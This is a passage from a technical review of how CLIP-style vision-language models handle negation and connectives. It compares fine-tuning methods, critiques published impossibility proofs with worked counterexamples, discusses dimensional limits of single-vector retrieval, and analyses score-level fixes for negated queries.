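CoN-CLIP and NegationCLIP learned from opposite kinds of caption. Singh and colleagues trained CoN-CLIP on 188,246 images from CC-Neg, where the negated caption always denies something that is in the picture. Their loss has three parts:

- Each image has to match its true caption over all the other true captions and all the negated ones.
- Each true caption has to match its own image over the other images, including a set of distractor images.
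- Each distractor image, which roughly fits a negated caption, has to match that caption.

The first part alone gives 99.8% accuracy on CC-Neg, while the second alone gives 56.1%, which is worse than the original CLIP. So nearly all the gain on CC-Neg comes from treating negated captions as wrong answers. The wording of the negations also seems to matter. When Singh and colleagues trained with the first part on CREPE's clumsier negations instead, accuracy on CC-Neg reached only 69.8%, though this could be partly because CREPE has fewer images.

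To show that CoN-CLIP generalises, Singh and colleagues also classified images with the prompt "this is a photo of a" followed by the class name, and then with "this is not a photo of a". Across eight datasets, adding "not" lowered CLIP's accuracy by 1 percentage point and CoN-CLIP's by 62. CoN-CLIP's ordinary accuracy is about 74%, so with "not" it still picks the prompt naming the image's true class about 12% of the time. Random choice would do so about 2% of the time, and a model that understood the prompt would almost never do so. CoN-CLIP's large drop would be expected if the negated prompts had nearly the same embedding as one another, the collapse that Alhamoud and colleagues saw in their plots.

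Park and colleagues kept the contrastive loss for NegationCLIP and trained only the text encoder. For 147,000 of their captions, a language model suggested a plausible object, a multimodal model confirmed that it was absent, and the language model added a statement of its absence to a COCO caption. The other 82,000 came from image questions whose answer was "no", so they also negate actions and attributes.

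On NegRefCOCOg, NegationCLIP's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 64.1%. A simpler version, apparently trained on captions that deny random objects, reached 62.1%. The ablation has no version trained on ordinary COCO captions, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from training on negation rather than from more training on COCO. The extra COCO training clearly had some effect, because ordinary recall@5 on COCO rose from 54.8% to 68.0%.

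Neither CoN-CLIP nor NegationCLIP handles the other's kind of negation. Xu writes that each does worse on it than the original CLIP, but his results show this only for CoN-CLIP. NegationCLIP scores 0.5 to 3.9 points higher than the original CLIP on CC-Neg, depending on model size.

Xu's Omni-NegCLIP combines the two kinds of caption and does well on both tests. On NegRefCOCOg, it gets three more of the 440 expressions right than NegationCLIP does, and Xu reports trying ten settings of one parameter on that test. A more serious problem is that a very simple rule could explain the combination of scores.

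A model can pass CC-Neg by subtracting the same amount from the score of every negated caption. This rule makes no difference on NegRefCOCOg, which compares image regions for a single caption. Xu's losses don't discourage the rule, since they compare true negated captions only with each other, never with false captions. The rule could therefore account for all of the 99.6% on CC-Neg, but not for the modest gain on NegRefCOCOg. VALSE or the NegBench questions would show whether the model follows this rule, but Xu reports neither.

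### Foils for whole captions and for their parts

LogicCLIP has the largest gains, but a familiar writing style may explain much of them. It scores 81.9% on everyday images but only 33.8% on the medical questions, where style is less of a clue and the original CLIP scores half as much. X-rays also look very different from LogicCLIP's training images, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

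CS-CLIP has better evidence that its gains aren't just familiarity with the foils. Kargi and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss matches an image with a whole caption and so gives the model little information about each part. They therefore split captions into units, such as "brown horse" or "horse near barn", and wrote a foil for each. If $u$ is the embedding of a correct unit, $\tilde u$ that of its foil, and $u_j$ that of a unit for image $j$ in the batch, the added loss for an image is

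$$-\log\frac{e^{v_I\cdot u/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_I\cdot u_j/\tau}+e^{v_I\cdot \tilde u/\tau}}.$$

A matching term without foils compares each unit with all the images. CS-CLIP combines this loss with the usual loss for whole captions, which includes NegCLIP's swapped captions. The table shows, in per cent, what each component contributes on the checked half-truths from COCO with Qwen's foils.

| Training on COCO | Noun phrase | Relation |
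|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 40.2 | 27.8 |
| Ordinary captions | 62.6 | 25.1 |
| Swapped captions as wrong answers (NegCLIP) | 62.2 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary captions and units, no foils | 66.9 | 25.1 |
| Ordinary captions and units with foils | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| Whole captions with noun-phrase foils | 71.7 | 36.5 |
| Whole captions with noun-phrase and relation foils | 66.5 | 82.7 |
| CS-CLIP | 73.6 | 79.2 |

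Training on units without foils does not improve accuracy on relations, but adding the foils raises it from 25.1% to 77.6%. Foils for whole captions work just as well on relations, so the gain there comes mainly from the foils rather than from splitting the caption. Splitting does raise accuracy on noun phrases by about seven points. These results fit the four-caption example, in which changing the competing captions changed the result even though the loss formula stayed the same.

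A model that has learned to reject one kind of error also doesn't automatically reject another. Training on foils with wrong noun phrases leaves accuracy on relations at 36.5%.

Familiarity with a particular language model's style doesn't seem to explain the gains. Kargi and colleagues trained one version on Qwen's foils and another on Mistral's. If style were decisive, the Mistral version should have scored higher on the test with Mistral's foils, but it scored 65.5% on noun phrases and 55.0% on relations, compared with 70.2% and 63.4% for the Qwen version. Accuracy also rises on images from CC3M, from 36.1% to 66.2%. The training lowers average zero-shot classification accuracy from 63.6% to 59.9%, though ordinary fine-tuning on COCO already lowers it to 62.0%.

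CS-CLIP may have achieved this without learning what "and" means. Under additive scoring, a half-truth scores below the anchor if its false part matches the image badly enough. Training on units with foils makes false parts match less well, so a model could pass the half-truth test and still add up its concepts as before. Rerunning the test with "or" in place of "and" would identify such a model, because the false part would still lower the score even though the caption would be true.

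## Whether the geometry of the shared space rules out logic

Better captions and foils improve how CLIP handles connectives, but the score is still a cosine between two vectors. If no arrangement of vectors could give scores that match the truth tables, training would eventually hit a limit. Two papers claim to prove that no such arrangement exists, but both proofs assume much more than that true captions score above false ones, and small counterexamples exist once those assumptions are relaxed. Geometry does impose a limit, but on more complicated captions than the ones CLIP gets wrong.

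### When every true caption must have a cosine of 1

Brody considers a set of images and basic descriptions, such as "an image of a cat". Every description is true of at least one image and false of at least one other, and every image has both true and false descriptions. The proof then requires the following:

- A basic description has a cosine of 1 with every image it is true of.
- A basic description has a cosine of −1 with every image it is false of.
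- A description with "and" or "or" has a cosine of 1 with every image it is true of.

Suppose a caption must have a cosine of 1 with every image it is true of and −1 with every image it is false of. If "a dog" is true of photograph $I$ and "a bicycle" is true of photograph $J$, then "a dog or a bicycle" is true of both. Vectors with a cosine of 1 point the same way, so $I$, $J$ and all three captions share one direction. Repeating this for other pairs puts every image and every basic description in that direction. But "a dog" is false of some photograph, so those two must also point in opposite directions, which is impossible.

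The requirements conflict even without "or". If a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle, its vector must equal the vectors for both "a dog" and "a bicycle", so the two captions have the same vector. A photograph of a dog alone would then need a cosine with that vector of 1 for "a dog" and −1 for "a bicycle", which is impossible. Brody's standard is therefore too strict even for recognising two objects, and we learn little about connectives from the failure to meet it.

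Brody points out that the proof doesn't cover a relaxed standard, such as a cosine of at least $1-\varepsilon$ for true descriptions. It is possible to work out how far the standard must relax. Suppose there are $n$ objects that can appear in any combination, and each object's caption must score at least $m$ when the object is present and at most $-m$ when it is absent. Let $\sigma_k$ be 1 if object $k$ is in image $I$ and −1 if it isn't. Then

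$$nm \le v_I\cdot\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sigma_k t_k \le \Big\lVert\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sigma_k t_k\Big\rVert.$$

The squared length on the right averages $n$ over all combinations of signs. At least one combination therefore has a length of $\sqrt n$ or less, so $m$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt n$. This limit is 0.71 for two objects and 0.1 for a hundred. Brody's contradiction therefore still holds for a small $\varepsilon$, but only because cosines that extreme are impossible.

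Correct ranking doesn't need extreme cosines. Write each photograph as $(1,a,b)$, where $a$ is 1 if it shows a dog and $b$ is 1 if it shows a bicycle, and both are 0 otherwise. Give the captions these vectors:

- "a dog and a bicycle": $(-1.5,\,1,\,1)$
- "a dog or a bicycle, or both": $(-0.5,\,1,\,1)$
- "a dog but no bicycle": $(-0.5,\,1,\,-1)$
- "neither a dog nor a bicycle": $(0.5,\,-1,\,-1)$

After normalisation, the cosines are:

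| Caption | Dog and bicycle | Dog only | Bicycle only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.14 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.73 |
| "or" | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| "but no" | −0.19 | 0.24 | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| "neither" | −0.58 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.33 |

Every true caption has a positive cosine with the photograph, and every false one has a negative cosine. The photographs therefore rank correctly for each caption, and the captions for each photograph. This takes three dimensions, while the smallest CLIP model discussed here has 512. The real CLIP differs in its caption vectors. In this example "a dog but no bicycle" has a negative weight on the bicycle, whereas Alshehri and colleagues found that CLIP gives the bicycle a positive weight, about 41% of the total.

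### Conditions for an ideal CLIP

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) state their conditions as inequalities instead of fixed cosines. They assume a simple world in which the object concepts exclude one another and don't outnumber the dimensions of the space. Each concept has one representative image and one caption, and the encoders can place these vectors anywhere in the space. Kang and colleagues argue that if the conditions conflict in this simple world, they must also conflict in the real one.

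| Condition | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Categorisation | An image matches the objects it shows better than other objects. Two images of a car in different colours are closer to each other than to an image of a ball. |
| 2. Attribute binding | A red car with a black ball has a different embedding from a black car with a red ball. |
| 3. Spatial relations | Moving an object changes the embedding. Images that share a location or relation are closer than images that don't. |
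| 4. Negation | "Not x" is far from "x", and two negated captions are closer to each other than the same captions without "not". |

Their claim is that a space that meets condition 1 can't meet any of the others. The argument begins with an image of two objects, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Kang and colleagues choose its vector $v$ to match these two objects as well as possible and all the other objects as badly as possible, which means maximising

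$$v\cdot\Big(2\,i(x_1)+2\,i(x_2)-\sum_{j=1}^{M} i(x_j)\Big).$$

Here $i(x_j)$ is the image embedding of object $x_j$ and $M$ is the number of objects. If the embeddings of all the objects sum to zero, the best $v$ points along $i(x_1)+i(x_2)$. The embedding of an image of two objects must then be the normalised sum of the embeddings of each object's image.

The weak step in Kang and colleagues' argument is taking the sum to be about zero. They do so because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are spread roughly symmetrically. But 500 random unit vectors typically have a sum of length $\sqrt{500}\approx 22$, while $2\,i(x_1)+2\,i(x_2)$ has a length of only about 2.8, so the term they drop is by far the larger one. Many vectors also satisfy Condition 1, because it requires only that the objects in the image score higher than the others, not that the match be the best possible.

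Sums may still describe CLIP's real embeddings fairly well. Kang and colleagues measured how closely COCO images match the labels of the objects they show, and found that the match weakens as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, it is about as weak as the match between object labels and images of random noise. A normalised sum would produce such a decline, since each of $n$ unrelated objects keeps only $1/\sqrt n$ of its original match. But measuring one trained model doesn't show that every model must behave this way.

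### Binding and spatial relations

For binding, Kang and colleagues' proof also needs the assumption that the embedding of a red car is the embedding of a car plus a multiple of the text embedding for "red", and likewise for a red ball. Adding the embeddings of a red car and a black ball then gives the same total as adding those of a black car and a red ball.

They report that the two scenes still have a cosine of about 1 when the vectors contain random noise. But their condition requires only that the cosine be below 1. If each coloured object also has a small component of its own, at right angles to everything else, that makes up a tenth of its squared length, the two scenes have a cosine of 0.9, which meets the condition. The probes that recover colours from CLIP's embeddings suggest that real embeddings have such components.

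The spatial proof uses three pictures of the same two objects. The first shares a location with the second and a spatial relation with the third, so it should be close to both. Kang and colleagues again place each picture where it best matches its true captions and is as far as possible from its false ones. Apart from what all three pictures have in common, this puts the second and third in exactly opposite directions, so the first can't point towards both.

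Suppose three captions have directions $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ that are at right angles to one another. The first picture fits all three captions, the second fits only the first two, and the third fits only the last. If a false caption contributes nothing to a picture's distinctive part, instead of a negative amount, the distinctive parts are $t_1+t_2+t_3$, $t_1+t_2$ and $t_3$. The first part now has a positive dot product with both of the others, and each picture still matches its true captions better than its false ones.

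### The proof about negation

With $t(\neg x)$ for the embedding of "not x", the conditions on negation are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{4.1:}\quad & t(x)\cdot t(\neg x) < t(y)\cdot t(\neg x)\\
\text{4.2:}\quad & i(x)\cdot t(\neg x) < i(x)\cdot t(y)\\
\text{4.3:}\quad & t(x)\cdot t(y) < t(\neg x)\cdot t(\neg y)
\end{aligned}$$

The reason for condition 4.3 is that "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are both true of many images, while no object is both a chair and a penguin. The supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?* derives a contradiction in four steps:

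1. The objects are equally distinct, so their vectors form a regular simplex, the most evenly spread arrangement possible. Any two have a cosine of $-1/(M-1)$, and all of them together sum to zero.
2. The vector for "not x" should match the images of all other objects as well as possible and the image of x as badly as possible. It therefore maximises $t(\neg x)\cdot\big(\sum_v i(v)-2\,i(x)\big)$.
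3. Because the sum is zero, the solution is $t(\neg x)=-i(x)$.
4. Reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them. "Not x" and "not y" are then exactly as similar as "x" and "y", but condition 4.3 requires them to be more similar.

The opening step doesn't follow from the argument given for it. Kang and colleagues minimise the variance of the cosines between objects, which makes all the cosines equal. Any shared value minimises the variance, including a positive one, but the vectors sum to zero only if that value is $-1/(M-1)$.

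The following counterexample is an independent check and doesn't come from the paper. Take directions $e_0, e_1, e_2,\dots$ at right angles to one another. Let the image and the caption for object $k$ both be $0.6\,e_0+0.8\,e_k$, and let "not k" be $0.7\,e_0-0.714\,e_k$. All the vectors share an offset along $e_0$, and negation reverses only the part that belongs to the object. The dot products are:

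- "x" with "not x": $0.42-0.57=-0.15$
- "x" with "y": $0.36$
- "y" with "not x": $0.42$
- "not x" with "not y": $0.49$

Since −0.15 is below 0.42, −0.15 is below 0.36, and 0.36 is below 0.49, all three conditions hold.

This arrangement violates two premises of the proof. Its object vectors all have a positive component along $e_0$, so they cannot sum to zero, and its "not" vectors do not satisfy the maximisation premise. Further checks show that the contradiction depends on both premises. The table gives the dot products for 101 objects.

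| Arrangement | Sum zero? | "Not" maximised? | x, not x | x, y | y, not x | not x, not y | Conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, as in the proof | yes | yes | −1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | fails 4.3 |
| Simplex, with "not x" as $0.8\,e_0-0.6\,x$ | yes | no | −0.60 | −0.01 | 0.006 | 0.64 | all |
| Objects at right angles | no | yes | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.96 | all |
| Shared offset | no | no | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 | all |

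In the row with "not x" as $0.8\,e_0-0.6\,x$, $e_0$ is a spare dimension that the objects don't use. The row with objects at right angles is especially damaging to the proof, because maximising satisfies every condition there, and Kang and colleagues themselves say that concepts in a high-dimensional space are approximately at right angles.

Maximising can also give a worse "not x", one that breaks condition 4.2. With the object vectors from the shared-offset arrangement, the solution has a cosine of 0.58 with x, which is higher than the 0.36 between x and y.

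The conditions are also an odd test of the match score. Conditions 4.1 and 4.3 compare captions with each other, which CLIP's score never does, and condition 4.2 compares two captions that are both false of the image. A more relevant test is whether true captions outscore false ones, and the shared-offset arrangement passes that too. For an image of a dog, the true captions "a dog" and "not a bicycle" score 1 and 0.42, while the false captions "a bicycle" and "not a dog" score 0.36 and −0.15.

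Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting the embeddings can't fix CLIP, and they propose a score that compares individual words with patches of the image. As a check, they fine-tuned CLIP on their artificial images. Accuracy went from 30.5% to 25.5% on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where chance is 25%, and from 45.9% to 49.1% on COCO images with two objects, where chance is 50%. The failure of one small training set doesn't show that no training could help, and a linear re-projection by Koishigarina and colleagues did recover binding in artificial scenes.

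### What an additive score cannot rank

Exclusive "or" is a real obstacle. Suppose an image's score for a caption is

$$s(a,b)=w_0+w_A a+w_B b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ record whether objects A and B are present. The weights can be any numbers, including negative ones, and each caption can have its own. For any choice of weights,

$$s(1,0)+s(0,1)=2w_0+w_A+w_B=s(1,1)+s(0,0).$$

"A or B but not both" is true of the two images on the left and false of the two on the right. A correct ranking would score both images on the left above both on the right, which would make the left side larger. The two sides are equal, so no weights give the correct ranking.

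Two objects allow sixteen truth tables, and only two of them fail in this way: exclusive "or" and its opposite, "both or neither". With more objects, more statements can fail, even if "or" is inclusive. For example, "a dog or a cat, with a bicycle or a scooter" is true of a photograph of a dog and a bicycle and of one of a cat and a scooter, but false of a photograph of a dog and a cat and of one of a bicycle and a scooter. Both pairs of photographs contain the same four objects, so an additive score again gives each pair the same sum.

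CLIP normalises its image embeddings, which makes the score slightly non-additive. With the vectors $(1,a,b)$ from the earlier example, this makes it possible to rank exclusive "or" correctly, but the lowest-scoring true image can score at most 0.03 above the highest-scoring false one. For "and", the gap can reach 0.34.

A better solution is to give the combination its own dimension. If the image encoder represents each photograph as $(1,a,b,ab)$, the last number is 1 only when both objects are present. The caption vector $(-0.5,\,1,\,1,\,-2)$ then gives positive scores to photographs with exactly one object and negative scores to those with neither or both. After normalisation, the gap between the two groups is 0.24. The score is still a cosine between two vectors. The image encoder can compute the extra number because it processes the whole photograph, but the text encoder would have to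 learn to use it.

### What the extra dimensions cost

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects. Alshehri and colleagues tested 3,081 pairs made from 79 objects, and giving each pair its own dimension would already take far more dimensions than CLIP has. A thousand objects form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

A linear score needs at least $2^n-1$ dimensions to rank the true combinations of $n$ objects above the false ones for every possible truth table. This follows from Radon's theorem, which states that any $d+2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the sets of all weighted averages of their points) overlap. No linear score can rank one of these groups entirely above the other, because a point in the overlap is a weighted average of each group's points. Exclusive "or" is an example with four points in two dimensions.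 Since $n$ objects have $2^n$ combinations, 512 dimensions are enough for nine objects but not for ten.

People would never write most of those captions, so it is more useful to count the different sets of images a search must return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on how many different sets a search can return. Their experiments use text, but the theorem applies to any system that gives each item and each query a single vector. Connectives make the problem harder because joining two unrelated conditions can create a new set of correct results.

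Suppose that for every set of $k$ items out of $n$, some query scores all items in the set at least $2\gamma$ above all the others. Queries for different sets must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere. The number of dimensions $d$ therefore satisfies

$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

The table gives the minimum that Weller and colleagues calculate for $\gamma=0.1$, a gap of 0.2.

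| Items in the collection | $k=2$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ | $k=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

CLIP's scores usually differ by much less. For a gap of 0.05, in line with those from the object replacements by Zhou and colleagues, the same formula requires at least 34 dimensions for sets of 10 images from a million, and at least 275 for sets of 100. CLIP's 512 dimensions exceed both lower bounds but may still not be enough.

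Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, give a more optimistic answer. They show that when $n$ is much larger than $k$, the largest possible gap $\gamma$ is about $1/(2\sqrt k)$, however many dimensions there are. For $k=100$ that is 0.05, so the two right-hand columns of the table give minimum dimensions for a gap that no space can achieve. They also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is necessary and sufficient for a gap close to this maximum. For a fixed $k$, a collection a thousand times larger therefore needs only a modest number of extra dimensions.

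If any positive gap is enough, $2k+1$ dimensions can separate every set of $k$ items from the rest, however large the collection. Pairs therefore need only five dimensions, but for a hundred items the gap that the construction guarantees is below one part in a billion, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent reliably.

Weller and colleagues also optimised the vectors directly, without an encoder, using a contrastive loss. They needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 items. Fitting a cubic curve to small cases like this, they estimated that 512 dimensions would handle every pair from about 500,000 items, which is a long extrapolation. The result also depends on the loss, as Bangachev and colleagues found that a sigmoid loss succeeded with far fewer dimensions than the contrastive loss.

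A single vector needs many more dimensions when queries nest connectives. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, study queries that join several conditions with "and", where each condition lists alternatives joined by "or". In their construction, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the number of conditions. For a system that stores several vectors per item, the growth is only polynomial. Such a system takes the best match for each condition, which works like "or", and then averages over the conditions, which works like "and".

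This theorem describes growth and gives no useful number for a short caption. Even with two conditions, each item in the construction has about 772 million yes-or-no properties. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also built ANDOR, a shopping benchmark with 50,000 products. After fine-tuning, models with several vectors per item scored about twice as high as single-vector models. The gap remained when one model learned both kinds of representation together, so a difference in training is a less likely explanation.

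### Room in the space is not enough

A suitable query vector can exist even if no encoder learns to produce it. LIMIT, a benchmark by Weller and colleagues, has simple queries about who likes a given thing, with no connectives and two correct documents each. Directly optimised vectors solve its 46-document version in 12 dimensions. The best embedding model tested has thousands of dimensions but finds fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results.

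Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, measured this difference on 20 text datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. Trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, one encoder retrieved every correct document for its training queries but only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries.

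The 95% is a loose upper bound, because each vector is fitted to the answers for one query. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, it is often easy to find a vector that picks out a few given items, even if no general rule connects the query to that vector. To test CLIP's image embeddings on connectives, one could adapt this method by fitting the best text vector for a caption such as "a dog but no bicycle" on some photographs and testing it on others. If it ranked the new photographs well, the image embeddings would contain enough information in a usable form, and the failure would lie in the text vector that CLIP produces for the caption.

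Wikum and colleagues also prove that finding the right encoder can be extremely hard. Their artificial task assigns each query a code whose digits each depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. This extends exclusive "or" to many words. A small neural network can produce perfect query vectors, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many measurements to do better than chance. Training on large batches resembles this kind of learning under some conditions. But a method that examines individual examples can solve the task quickly. An exclusive "or" of two objects is also much easier, because a learner could try every pair of words.

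## Repairs that leave the encoders unchanged

The caption "a beach but no people" can rank empty beaches first only if people in a photograph lower that photograph's score. Several groups have tried to do this without retraining CLIP, by changing the caption's vector or the scoring formula. Their results help locate the fault, because if a frozen CLIP finds empty beaches after such a change, its encoders already represent beaches and people well enough, and the failure lies in how "no" affects the score.

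The table gives illustrative cosines for three photographs, which the worked examples below all use.

| Photograph | "a beach" | "people" | "a beach and people" | "a beach but no people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty beach | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Crowded beach | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Crowded street | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

For the full query, in the right-hand column, the crowded beach wrongly comes first.

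### Taking "people" out of the caption

Aggarwal and colleagues use a rule-based parser to find the negated phrase, here "people". They then remove the part of the caption's vector that points in the direction of "people". If $q$ is the embedding of the whole caption and $p$ that of "people", this leaves

$$q' = q-(q\cdot p)\,p.$$

Suppose $q\cdot p=0.7$. Before normalisation, a photograph's new score is its match with the whole caption minus 0.7 times its match with "people":

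- Empty beach: $0.24-0.7\times0.18=0.114$
- Crowded beach: $0.27-0.7\times0.24=0.102$
- Crowded street: $0.21-0.7\times0.25=0.035$

The empty beach now ranks first because the crowded beach's lead of 0.03 on the full query is smaller than 0.7 times its lead of 0.06 on "people", or 0.042. If its lead on the full query were larger than 0.042, the crowded beach would still rank first.

The removal also takes away much of what all captions have in common, which lowers the scores. After normalisation the empty beach gets 0.160, well below the 0.22 it gets for "a beach and people", so the model would not choose the true caption in a multiple-choice question. Adding the anchor, the mean embedding of a few neutral words, corrects this. If the anchor matches every photograph at 0.20 and has a cosine of 0.75 with both $q$ and $p$, a simple version that adds the whole anchor to $q'$ changes the three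 normalised scores to 0.224, 0.216 and 0.168. The photographs stay in the same order, and the true caption now scores slightly higher than "a beach and people" on the empty beach.

On NegBench, Aggarwal and colleagues report that the correction raises CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy from 25.5% to 67.0% and its retrieval score from 50.9% to 56.1%. It also raises the multiple-choice accuracy of a NegCLIP model already fine-tuned on negated captions, from 54.0% to 66.2%.

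Another of their tests suggests that the correction mostly erases the negated concept. For each image from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of object, the model chooses among ten captions such as "This image does not depict a truck". CLIP picks the caption that denies the true class 89.8% of the time, and the corrected CLIP picks it 10.2% of the time. The other nine captions are all true, so a model that understood them would almost never pick the false one. Aggarwal and colleagues take the 10.2% as a sign of good understanding because it matches random chance, but one would also expect chance performance if the correction made the ten captions nearly identical to the model.

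### A region near "beach" and far from "people"

*SpaceVLM* argues that a region represents a phrase like "not a cat" better than a point does, because very different images fit the phrase. A language model splits the query into an affirmed part $A$ ("a beach") and a negated part $N$ ("people"), both worded without negation. The method then draws a cap on the sphere around each part's embedding, containing every direction whose cosine with that embedding is at least $t$. The query's region lies inside the cap around $A$ and outside the cap around $N$.

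To score images, the method uses the direction at the middle of this region:

$$d=\sin\!\left(\alpha+\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)t_A-\sin\!\left(\alpha-\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)t_N,$$

where $\alpha=\arccos t$ and $\theta$ is the angle between $t_A$ and $t_N$. So the query ends up as one vector after all, despite the paper's argument that no single vector can represent negation. (That argument overlooks the possibility that the score separating cats from other images is negative.)

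With $t=0.9$ and a cosine of 0.8 between the two parts, $d$ is proportional to $t_A-0.185\,t_N$. Before normalisation, the empty beach scores 0.237 and the crowded one 0.216. The formula subtracts $N$ only if the caps overlap. At $t=0.95$, they don't overlap when the cosine between the parts is below about 0.8, so the formula would add $N$ instead.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on the NegBench questions for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, with and without this method.

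| Correct answer | COCO: CLIP | COCO: with SpaceVLM | VOC2007: CLIP | VOC2007: with SpaceVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 70.0 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 85.8 |
| Hybrid | 38.4 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.8 |
| Negation | 6.6 | 71.8 | 3.0 | 84.2 |
| All | 39.2 | 66.3 | 37.9 | 81.1 |

Negation questions improve most. The method also raises BioMedCLIP's accuracy on the X-ray negation task from 45.5% to 67.4%, slightly above its 66.8% on the control task. These results show that the frozen encoders can recognise the objects and conditions, but not that CLIP understands "no", because its text encoder never processes the word. The researchers also trained the language model to do the splitting, by fine-tuning it on small subsets of the COCO retrieval captions and the VOC2007 questions.

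In retrieval, subtraction raises recall@5 on negated COCO captions from 47.9% to 55.1%. But Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar found in *Negation Through Affirmation* that just deleting the negated statement gives 53.6%, so most of this gain doesn't require subtraction.

*Negation Matters* (Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) extends SpaceVLM by using a larger language model, which also writes a version of the caption without the negation ("a beach with people") and grades the negation as strong, moderate or weak. The final score combines three query directions and subtracts a penalty for how well the photograph matches the negated concept. Recall@1 on COCO is almost the same as SpaceVLM's, at 30.2% compared with 29.9%. On video, it rises from 26.1% to 28.9%.

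The extension's main direction, used alone, reaches 27.2% on COCO, which is lower than SpaceVLM's score. This may be because the extension's formula, as printed, adds the negated part when the caps overlap, whereas SpaceVLM's algorithm subtracts it.

### Penalising people in the photograph

Kim and colleagues distinguish between ignoring a negated concept and rejecting it. To reject "people", a score must fall when people are present. Their method, Know-Thy-Not, uses a parser to find the negated concept, removes its direction from the caption and subtracts a separate penalty. For a query with one affirmed and one negated concept, the penalty simplifies to

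$$w\left[\sigma\big(50(n-a)\big)-\tfrac14\right],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $a$ and $n$ are the photograph's matches with the affirmed and negated concepts. The weight $w$ is $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ candidate images or captions. With 100 candidates, the crowded beach's penalty is 0.026 higher than the empty beach's.

The table shows results for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B and for the largest SigLIP 2 model that Kim and colleagues tested. Results on the questions are accuracy, and results on COCO-Confusion are mean average precision for queries with two concepts, both in per cent.

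| Model and score | COCO questions | VOC2007 questions | Recall@5 with a denial | COCO-Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 24.4 | 27.2 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| with the negated direction removed | 70.0 | 75.5 | 58.3 | 73.2 |
| with removal and penalty | 79.5 | 92.1 | 62.0 | 82.8 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 23.9 | 23.8 | 71.5 | 61.5 |
| with the negated direction removed | 55.1 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
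| with removal and penalty | 81.0 | 94.6 | 75.9 | 87.1 |

The COCO-Confusion column is the best evidence here that a frozen model can rank images correctly when the text contains a denial, because finding the affirmed object isn't enough on that test. All nine models in the study improved.

Kim and colleagues reuse Aggarwal and colleagues' multiple-choice results for CLIP ViT-B/32 with the direction removed. They reran the correction on the eight other models, apparently without the anchor, and accuracy on COCO ranged from 38% to 63%. On VOC2007, the correction lowered one model's accuracy from 31.9% to 25.4%. The missing anchor may partly explain these results, though the models and parsers also differ.

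Kim and colleagues argue that a single text vector can at best ignore a concept, so rejecting one needs a separate penalty. But their penalty increases with $n-a$, so on its own it ranks photographs exactly as the single vector $t_A-t_N$ would. Removing a direction gives the concept zero weight only because the method subtracts exactly the projection. Subtracting more would make the weight negative. A useful control would be to run COCO-Confusion with $t_A-t_N$ as the query.

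The formula outside the encoders has even more influence on the multiple-choice questions. With four captions, $w$ is 0.5, so the formula can raise the score of a caption of the form "A but not B" by up to 0.125 or lower it by up to 0.375. Both limits are far larger than the usual gaps between CLIP's scores.

CLIPGlasses, the method in *Not Just What's There*, learns its penalty. A small network called Lens takes features from CLIP's text encoder and tries to produce the embedding of the negated concept. Another, called Frame, uses the image and the text to predict a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out CLIP's temperature, the score becomes

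$$s(I,c)-\lambda\max(v_I\cdot t_{\text{neg}},0),$$

where $t_{\text{neg}}$ is the output of Lens. CLIPGlasses needs no parser once trained, but Lens learns from captions whose negated object is already known.

After training on CC-Neg, the method gets 96.6% on held-out examples from that dataset and 34.5% on the COCO questions from NegBench. The penalty may explain the difference. Even an empty beach has a positive match with "people", so the penalty also lowers the scores of true negated captions. With $\lambda=0.6$, the negated caption scores 0.132 on the empty beach and 0.126 on the crowded one, which is the right order. But on the empty beach, it now scores far below the false caption "a beach and people", which still scores 0.22. Lowering the score of every negated caption works well on CC-Neg because the negated caption there is always false.

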